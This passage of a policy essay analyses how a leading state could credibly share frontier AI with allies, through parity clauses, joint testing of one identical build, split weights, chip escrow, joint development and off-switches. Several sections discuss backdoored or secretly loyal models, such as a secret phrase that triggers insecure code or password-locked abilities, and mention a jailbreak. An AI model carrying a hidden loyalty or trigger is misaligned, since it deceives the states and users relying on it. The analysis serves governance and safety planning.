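Laboratory evidence also suggests that reputation works poorly when buyers cannot judge what they received. In the 2011 experiment, letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with work by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found that reputation improved trade in experience goods, whose quality buyers learn after purchase. Crypto AG, the Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines, had an excellent reputation for decades because its customers did not know what they were buying.

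Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would restrain a state with overwhelming power, but they think it would still have some effect. Such a state might still prefer being admired to being feared. They also cite a survey experiment in which Takei found that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances more credible.

A good record can still help while A needs its partners. Justen recommends that the United States make smaller commitments to share AI in the coming years and keep them, so that other states have a reason to believe larger ones. B could learn something from this record, especially about promises that are easy to check. But a state that planned to cheat could also keep its small promises until it had enough to gain from breaking a large one.

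### When a hollow deal is better than none

Most states have no frontier programme to give up. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and counts only two in the world that do. If such a state's outside option is worth 1, it gains even from a degraded model worth 2, so it should accept A's offer however little it trusts A.

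Secret control is a better reason to refuse. If a secretly controlled model is worth −4, even a state with an outside option of 1 should refuse unless it thinks A is at least 36% likely to be sincere. A degraded model can also be worth less than 2 if the recipient does not know it is degraded and relies on it too heavily.

States with little to give up also have little leverage. If they will accept anything, A has no reason to share its best AI with them, and they cannot threaten to resume racing because they were never in the race.

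A hollow deal may be better than nothing for a state like B, but that is mainly a reason for A to promise less. Suppose A openly offers older weights, which B values at 6 and is confident it will receive. B should prefer them to a promise of the newest model that it believes with only 40% confidence. If B values the newest model at 10 and a hollow deal at 2, that promise is worth 10 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6, or 5.2.

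## Sharing terms that recipients can check and that are hard to reverse

State B might reasonably choose an older model that it is sure to receive over a promise of the newest one. But state A can make the promise of the newest model more credible by accepting terms that would reveal whether it delivered a weaker model, put the model beyond A's control, or make A forfeit something valuable if it broke its word. B can also take some precautions without A's help.

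### A benchmark for parity

A parity clause promises B a model as good as the one another party uses, so it must name that party. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguishes three benchmarks. Parity with A's commercial market is the easiest to obtain. B could also ask to join restricted schemes such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for cyber defence. Parity with A's government is the hardest to obtain. Leicht said in June 2026 that no existing deal guaranteed even commercial parity.

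Commercial parity has a large loophole. Leicht points out that the June shutdown of Fable 5 did not violate it, because Americans lost the model too. He sees parity mainly as insurance against a world in which American firms have abundant frontier AI and foreign firms do not. It suits that purpose, since a government that lets every domestic company use a model can hardly call the model too dangerous for allied companies. But parity would not help B if A's armed forces used a better model that no company could buy.

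B gave up the chance to match A's government, so its clause should refer to the models that A's agencies use. Developers can give the US government a preview of up to 30 days, which RUSI describes as exclusive, and strict equality would conflict with that preview. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 30 days of progress is about one point, so B could usually concede a fixed head start of that length without losing much. Hacking is an exception, because a month may be long enough to find and exploit flaws in B's networks. B could ask A to report any flaws it finds in widely used software during that month, though A's intelligence agencies would probably object.

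### Testing one identical build

A promise of parity is of little use to B if B cannot compare the two models. A could agree to produce a single build (one finished version of the model file) for both states. Testers from both countries would examine it together and record its hash. B's inspectors could then visit A's agencies, at sites B chose, and check that the files in use had the same hash.

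This would catch A if it sent B an older model or one with abilities removed, but it would not expose abilities that A had locked behind a password in the shared file. A's agencies could also get better results from the same file by giving it more computing power or better tools.

If A's own ministries run the same build as the recipients, A has a reason not to plant certain backdoors. For example, if a secret phrase made the model write insecure code, anyone who learned the phrase could use it against A. But sharing a build doesn't give A a reason to avoid making the model loyal to A, because that loyalty wouldn't harm A's ministries.

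The main drawback for A is that any weakness B's testers found would also exist in A's own systems, so A would have to trust the testers to keep it secret. The inspections would also show B which sites used AI and perhaps what for.

According to The Straits Times, the United States let developers share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute again in October, but this only gave the developers more freedom to cooperate. B would want a right to test that did not depend on A's permission each time.

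### Notice and reasons

Andersson Lipcsey (2026) notes that Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including NATO, only ten days before the June order cut them off. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out that the US government gave customers no notice.

Six months' notice would give B's ministries time to move their work to another model. If A wanted to leave the treaty altogether, B would need much longer notice to give it time to rebuild a frontier programme it had closed years earlier.

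A would want an exception for emergencies, and could then call every restriction an emergency measure. The treaty could let A act at once but make the restriction lapse after 14 days unless an outside panel upheld it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so this rule would have forced a decision only four days before they ended, but customers would have known from the start when to expect it.

Even if A refused to show the panel its intelligence, the panel could still answer some narrower questions, such as whether A had restricted its own agencies in the same way and whether a freely available model had the same dangerous ability. Anthropic ran tests on the second question in June, and independent experts could have repeated them.

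Although a panel could not force A to reconnect B, it could free B from its promise not to build frontier models and could order A to pay compensation. Without some such consequence, a ruling in B's favour would be of little use.

### A's pledge, rewritten

A originally promised B "access to its most advanced AI systems". A tighter version might read as follows.

1. **Purpose.** A will ensure that B's AI systems are as capable as those A's government uses, and that A can neither switch them off nor secretly steer them.
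2. **Delivery.** Within 30 days of any agency or contractor of A starting to use a new general-purpose model, other than for testing, A will give B the weights and the software needed to run it equally well.
3. **Identity.** B will receive the same build. Both states will test it together, and B may inspect the copies that A's agencies use.
4. **Limits.** A will list every ability it has removed. It may add a limit later only if it gives written reasons, and the limit will lapse after 14 days unless the panel upholds it.
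5. **Exit.** A will give two years' notice before leaving. B will keep all the weights it has received, along with enough researchers and chips to restart its programme. If A breaks the treaty, B may restart at once.

This version rules out most of the deliveries A could have defended under the original wording. A could no longer offer only a medical model, an account it could close, or last year's system. If A finds a gap in the detailed terms, the panel can apply the statement of purpose.

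A could still get around the treaty by giving its intelligence agencies a set of specialised models and arguing that none of them was general-purpose. The treaty could instead cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but A could stay just below the limit, and models below it would become more capable each year as training methods improved.

A could also let its AI companies use their best model for their own research and delay giving it to any government agency. Clause 2 would not oblige A to share that model, even if it was speeding up the development of A's next models. B should therefore extend the clause to cover models that developers use internally. A would strongly resist this, because companies use unfinished models all the time and would have to hand over systems they had not yet made safe.

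Even if the treaty were perfectly drafted, B couldn't demand a model without knowing it existed. A might also run a thousand times as many copies as B could afford. The treaty could ban secret loyalties, but that wouldn't make them any easier to find.

### Weights that no single state controls

The rewritten pledge gives B its own copy of the weights, so A cannot withdraw a model it has delivered. But B then also has everything it would need to misuse the model. States could instead share control so that neither A nor B could use the model alone.

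The philosopher William MacAskill proposes such an arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

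The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that could be used to divide the encryption key. A simple version, in which any two of three states can recover the key, works like this:

- The secret key is 7. The project picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x.
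- It gives each state one point on the line. The states receive (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16).
- Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point lies on infinitely many lines, so one state alone cannot work out the key.

To require six states, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which even someone with five shares learns nothing about the key.

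This protects the model in storage, but somebody has to decrypt it to run it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Once the model was running there, American officials might be able to copy the weights from the machines and ignore the other founders. Chips that keep the weights encrypted during use would make this harder, although researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken such protections.

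MacAskill therefore adds off-switches on the data centres, which the leaders of any founding member could use. If the United States seized the project, any of the others could shut it down. But the risk of a mistake grows with the number of states that hold a switch. If each of the nine had a 1% chance a year of using its switch wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful use each year would be almost 9%. MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

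Under the voting rules, a partner in this project could help stop the United States from deploying a model alone but could not make it share one. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so either the United States or any four founders together could block them.

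To guard against hidden influence, the proposal also says that the rules for the AI's behaviour should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person, and that changing those rules would be a major decision. Members would still have to check that the company had trained the model to follow them. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and says he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote it.

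### Chips held abroad as a deposit

The deposit that Patell and Guest suggest would sit in escrow, meaning that a third party would hold it and A would lose it for breaking its word. They identify three problems:

- If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat afterwards.
- A deposit large enough to deter A might be too large for it to accept, especially as powerful AI could make today's fortunes look small.
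- A very powerful A might take the deposit back by force.

They suggest using AI chips to deal with the first problem. A could keep a large number of chips in another country and use them remotely for its own work. It would never need them back, so there would be no date after which it could safely cheat. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips as soon as it noticed, so A would have to move against the host and its victim at the same time.

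The deposit has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. Cheating saved A 5 units in the earlier example, so a deposit worth just over 5 would deter A if B was certain to notice. If B had a 50% chance of noticing, the deposit would have to be worth more than 10, and if B had a 10% chance, more than 50. Escrow is therefore better suited to preventing an open cut-off than a secret loyalty, which is harder to detect.

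The chips would also lose value as newer ones appeared, so A would have to keep replacing them. If B held the chips, A might fear that B would invent a violation to keep them. A neutral host and an independent panel would reduce that fear. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

### Building the model together

B would have the best protection if its own engineers helped build the model. They could inspect the training data, watch the training and keep a copy of the result. Joint work would also keep B's researchers in practice, so B could restart its own programme more easily. But A would have to reveal the training methods that gave it its lead.

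Since A may refuse, some researchers propose joint development without a leading state. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies, which it calls AI bridge powers. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and members would contribute money, computing power and data in return for guaranteed access. The members' differing interests would also make it harder for any one member to withhold the model from the rest.

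The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Even so, Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could produce frontier models. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its computing cluster $20.6 billion.

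Leicht's estimate is far higher, at around $500 billion over four years. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The blueprint's figures are for a single training run and a single cluster, while Leicht's is for a programme that keeps up with the leaders, which is what a partner would need to stop relying on them. The blueprint proposes trying to save money by betting on new methods instead of matching American spending, but American companies can look for new methods too.

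Such a project would still depend on American suppliers. Leicht told his interviewer, Reed, that it would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and probably American coding agents to help write the software. The US government could withhold both, and it could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a sign that Washington might object. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter about the Pax Silica partnership, which stated that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent project by US allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

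Members would have time to respond to an American ban because the chips they already own would keep working. Delay is a problem for the project itself, however. Abecassis and colleagues expected five large European computing centres by 2027, but Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. Leicht thinks every six months of delay adds roughly $100 billion to the cost of catching up.

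### Trading data centres for access

Most states can afford neither a frontier programme nor a large share in one. Leicht recommends that these states offer AI companies something the companies need, in a deal he calls compute for access. The state makes it easy for a company to build a data centre on its territory, and the company guarantees the state the same models that American customers can buy.

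Companies want to serve more customers than their present data centres allow. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to Leicht, so a country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could make a good offer. A company that accepted would also be less exposed to local opposition and political risk in the United States.

Leicht prefers contracts with companies because governments tend to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. For example, talks on a technology deal between Britain and the United States stalled after Washington brought up food safety standards. A company with a data centre in the partner country would have a reason to lobby Washington on that country's behalf, since a ban on access could cause the company to breach its contract and lose the computing power.

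But a company cannot guarantee access to a model if its government may forbid it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can also change their minds, as OpenAI did when it pulled back from its part of the British deal, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with one power does not guarantee a country the best models in a crisis.

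Trading compute for access is therefore a reasonable bargain for ordinary commercial models but weak protection for a government's most sensitive work. For restricted models, Leicht expects the United States to require shared security standards, including checks on a firm's ties to China. A partner that met them would have a better case for an exemption from any future ban.

### Spare suppliers and a fallback model

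Leicht also suggests precautions against each risk he describes. To avoid worsening terms, a country should make sure its data centres and software work with several companies' models. To guard against throttling, it should buy computing capacity in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own territory. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it should run its most important security systems in secure data centres at home and have access to a weaker model from a dependable ally. He gives the French company Mistral as an example of a developer European countries could support jointly.

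Having several suppliers helps only if no single government can stop them all. The June order covered only Anthropic, but a broader one would have cut off OpenAI's models too. Adding a Chinese open model would reduce that risk and let officials compare its answers with those of the American models, but they might trust it even less.

A fallback also has drawbacks. Leicht warns that governments may push hospitals, firms and ministries to use a weaker national model to keep its developer in business. He thinks a country should support such a developer only if doing so does not hinder imports of better AI. Brookings recommends keeping a reserve of open-weight models and chips. This is much cheaper than supporting a developer, but the reserve models will fall behind if companies stop publishing their best work.

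B has another reason to maintain a fallback, because the researchers who kept it up to date could examine A's deliveries and B could threaten more convincingly to resume frontier development. A might accept a fallback if B agreed to limit the size of its training runs, but it would object more strongly if B published the model. Leicht points out that an open model four months behind the frontier would give American defenders only four months to prepare before everyone, including terrorists, had the same abilities.

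### Allied off-switches on American data centres

A separate Forethought essay on middle powers goes further. It advises them to demand the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces, because the United States needs their help to compete with China. The essay says they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses.

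The essay warns that the United States could go back on the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. It therefore suggests that, at a late stage, allies should demand off-switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. Unlike the switches in MacAskill's proposal, which cover a shared project, these would cover a country's own infrastructure.

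The threat is too extreme for most forms of hollow compliance. No ally would destroy a data centre because its model was six months old or ran slowly during trade talks. Even after a complete cut-off, using the switch would destroy the computing power the ally wanted to use again. It could also start a war. Washington might treat it as an armed attack, or move against the switches first if it feared an ally was about to use them. An enemy that hacked a switch could cause the same crisis.

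The essay acknowledges that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war. Brookings advises against even the milder threats. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and materials that American AI depends on, but Brookings believes that using that dependence against the United States would provoke the confrontation they should be trying to avoid.

As a backup, the Forethought essay suggests that allies insist on a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries, and perhaps also to guarantee them equal access to frontier AI. The system would be openly loyal to the agreement rather than secretly loyal to one state. But the United States could retrain or replace it unless the country gave up that power, and giving it up would mean handing permanent political and military control to an AI. The essay compares verifying such a commitment to predicting who would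 win a civil war.

### The leading state's case

A also has good reasons to refuse some of these terms. Each additional state that holds the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each holder had a 2% chance a year of having them stolen, ten holders would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft. Everyone, including A, would face the consequences. Abecassis and colleagues themselves expect security agencies to press for strict limits on releasing models that can help people build weapons.

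A also cannot repair a model it no longer controls. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts how Anthropic was able to add safeguards to Fable 5 after the June jailbreak. If B had held the weights, it could have kept using the old version.

B may change too. A new government in B might turn against A, or an official might sell the model to a country A regards as an enemy. B might also restart its frontier programme in secret while keeping everything it had received. Hosted access lets A stop sharing if B cheats. Giving up that power would protect B from a dishonest A, but an honest A would lose its safeguard against cheating.

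Some monitoring is prudent for similar reasons. A terrorist group in B could use the model to plan an attack, and a provider that kept no records might never notice.

A still gains from offering terms that partners can accept. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States needs to become the world's main AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative, and that US diplomats should address customers' worries about sovereignty.

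### Where both sides can agree

Some terms would place very little burden on an honest A. It could declare its limits before B signed, give reasons for new ones, accept a fixed maximum delay, and give notice of non-urgent changes. A would lose some freedom to act quickly, but B would have less reason to keep a rival programme.

A and B could also compromise on monitoring. B could run the model in a data centre that met A's security standards and have its own staff look for dangerous use and report serious cases to A, without showing A every request. A would have to trust B's staff, but it could ask for a joint investigation after an incident.

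A and B could also agree that A would host its newest model for B under a parity clause and give B the weights of a somewhat older one. If the older model was a year behind and progress continued at 14 points a year, a cut-off would set B back 14 points instead of leaving it with nothing. But the older model would have to be better than the free ones, and in July 2026 it would have had to be less than about five months old to meet that standard. A would find such a recent model harder to give up, although similar open models would weaken its argument that sharing was dangerous.

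A might also limit full sharing to a few states with strong security. The trusted-partner scheme that G7 leaders discussed would have covered only a "limited number", according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Fewer holders would mean fewer opportunities for theft, but the states left out would still have good reason to distrust A.

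Other terms require A to choose whether to give up some control or secrecy. B is not fully independent if A can stop it from using the newest model. Shared control can require several states to agree, but then B depends on those states as well. B cannot be sure that A has no better model unless A opens its secret data centres. To rule out most kinds of tampering, B would have to follow the training so closely that it would learn much of what A knows about building AI. A state may have honest reasons to refuse all of this, but it should not then promise full parity and independence.

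| Remedy | Against degradation | Against withdrawal | Against hidden influence | Main cost to the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity clause and joint testing | Strong for models the partner knows about | None | Discourages some backdoors, but not a loyalty to the leader | A smaller lead, and partners who know its models' weaknesses |
| Notice and outside review | Exposes unjustified limits | Gives the partner time to switch | None | Less freedom in an emergency |
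| Weights held by the partner | Strong only with a parity clause | Strong for models already delivered | Allows deeper audits | Theft or misuse that it cannot undo |
| Split weights and shared off-switches | Makes it harder to use the joint model alone | Deters a takeover, but does not guarantee access | Some, if members oversee training | Other states can block or shut down the project |
| Chips in escrow | Weak unless the partner can prove a breach | Good against an open cut-off | Very weak | Chips it could lose in a dispute |
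| Joint development | Strong | Strong, except for chip supplies | The best available | Its training secrets |
| Compute for access | Covers commercial models only | Gives companies a reason to lobby | None | Little, since its companies gain capacity |
| Several suppliers and a fallback model | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Lets the partner compare answers | Less leverage and fewer sales |
| Allied off-switches on its data centres | Very weak | May deter a complete cut-off | None | A risk of sabotage and war |
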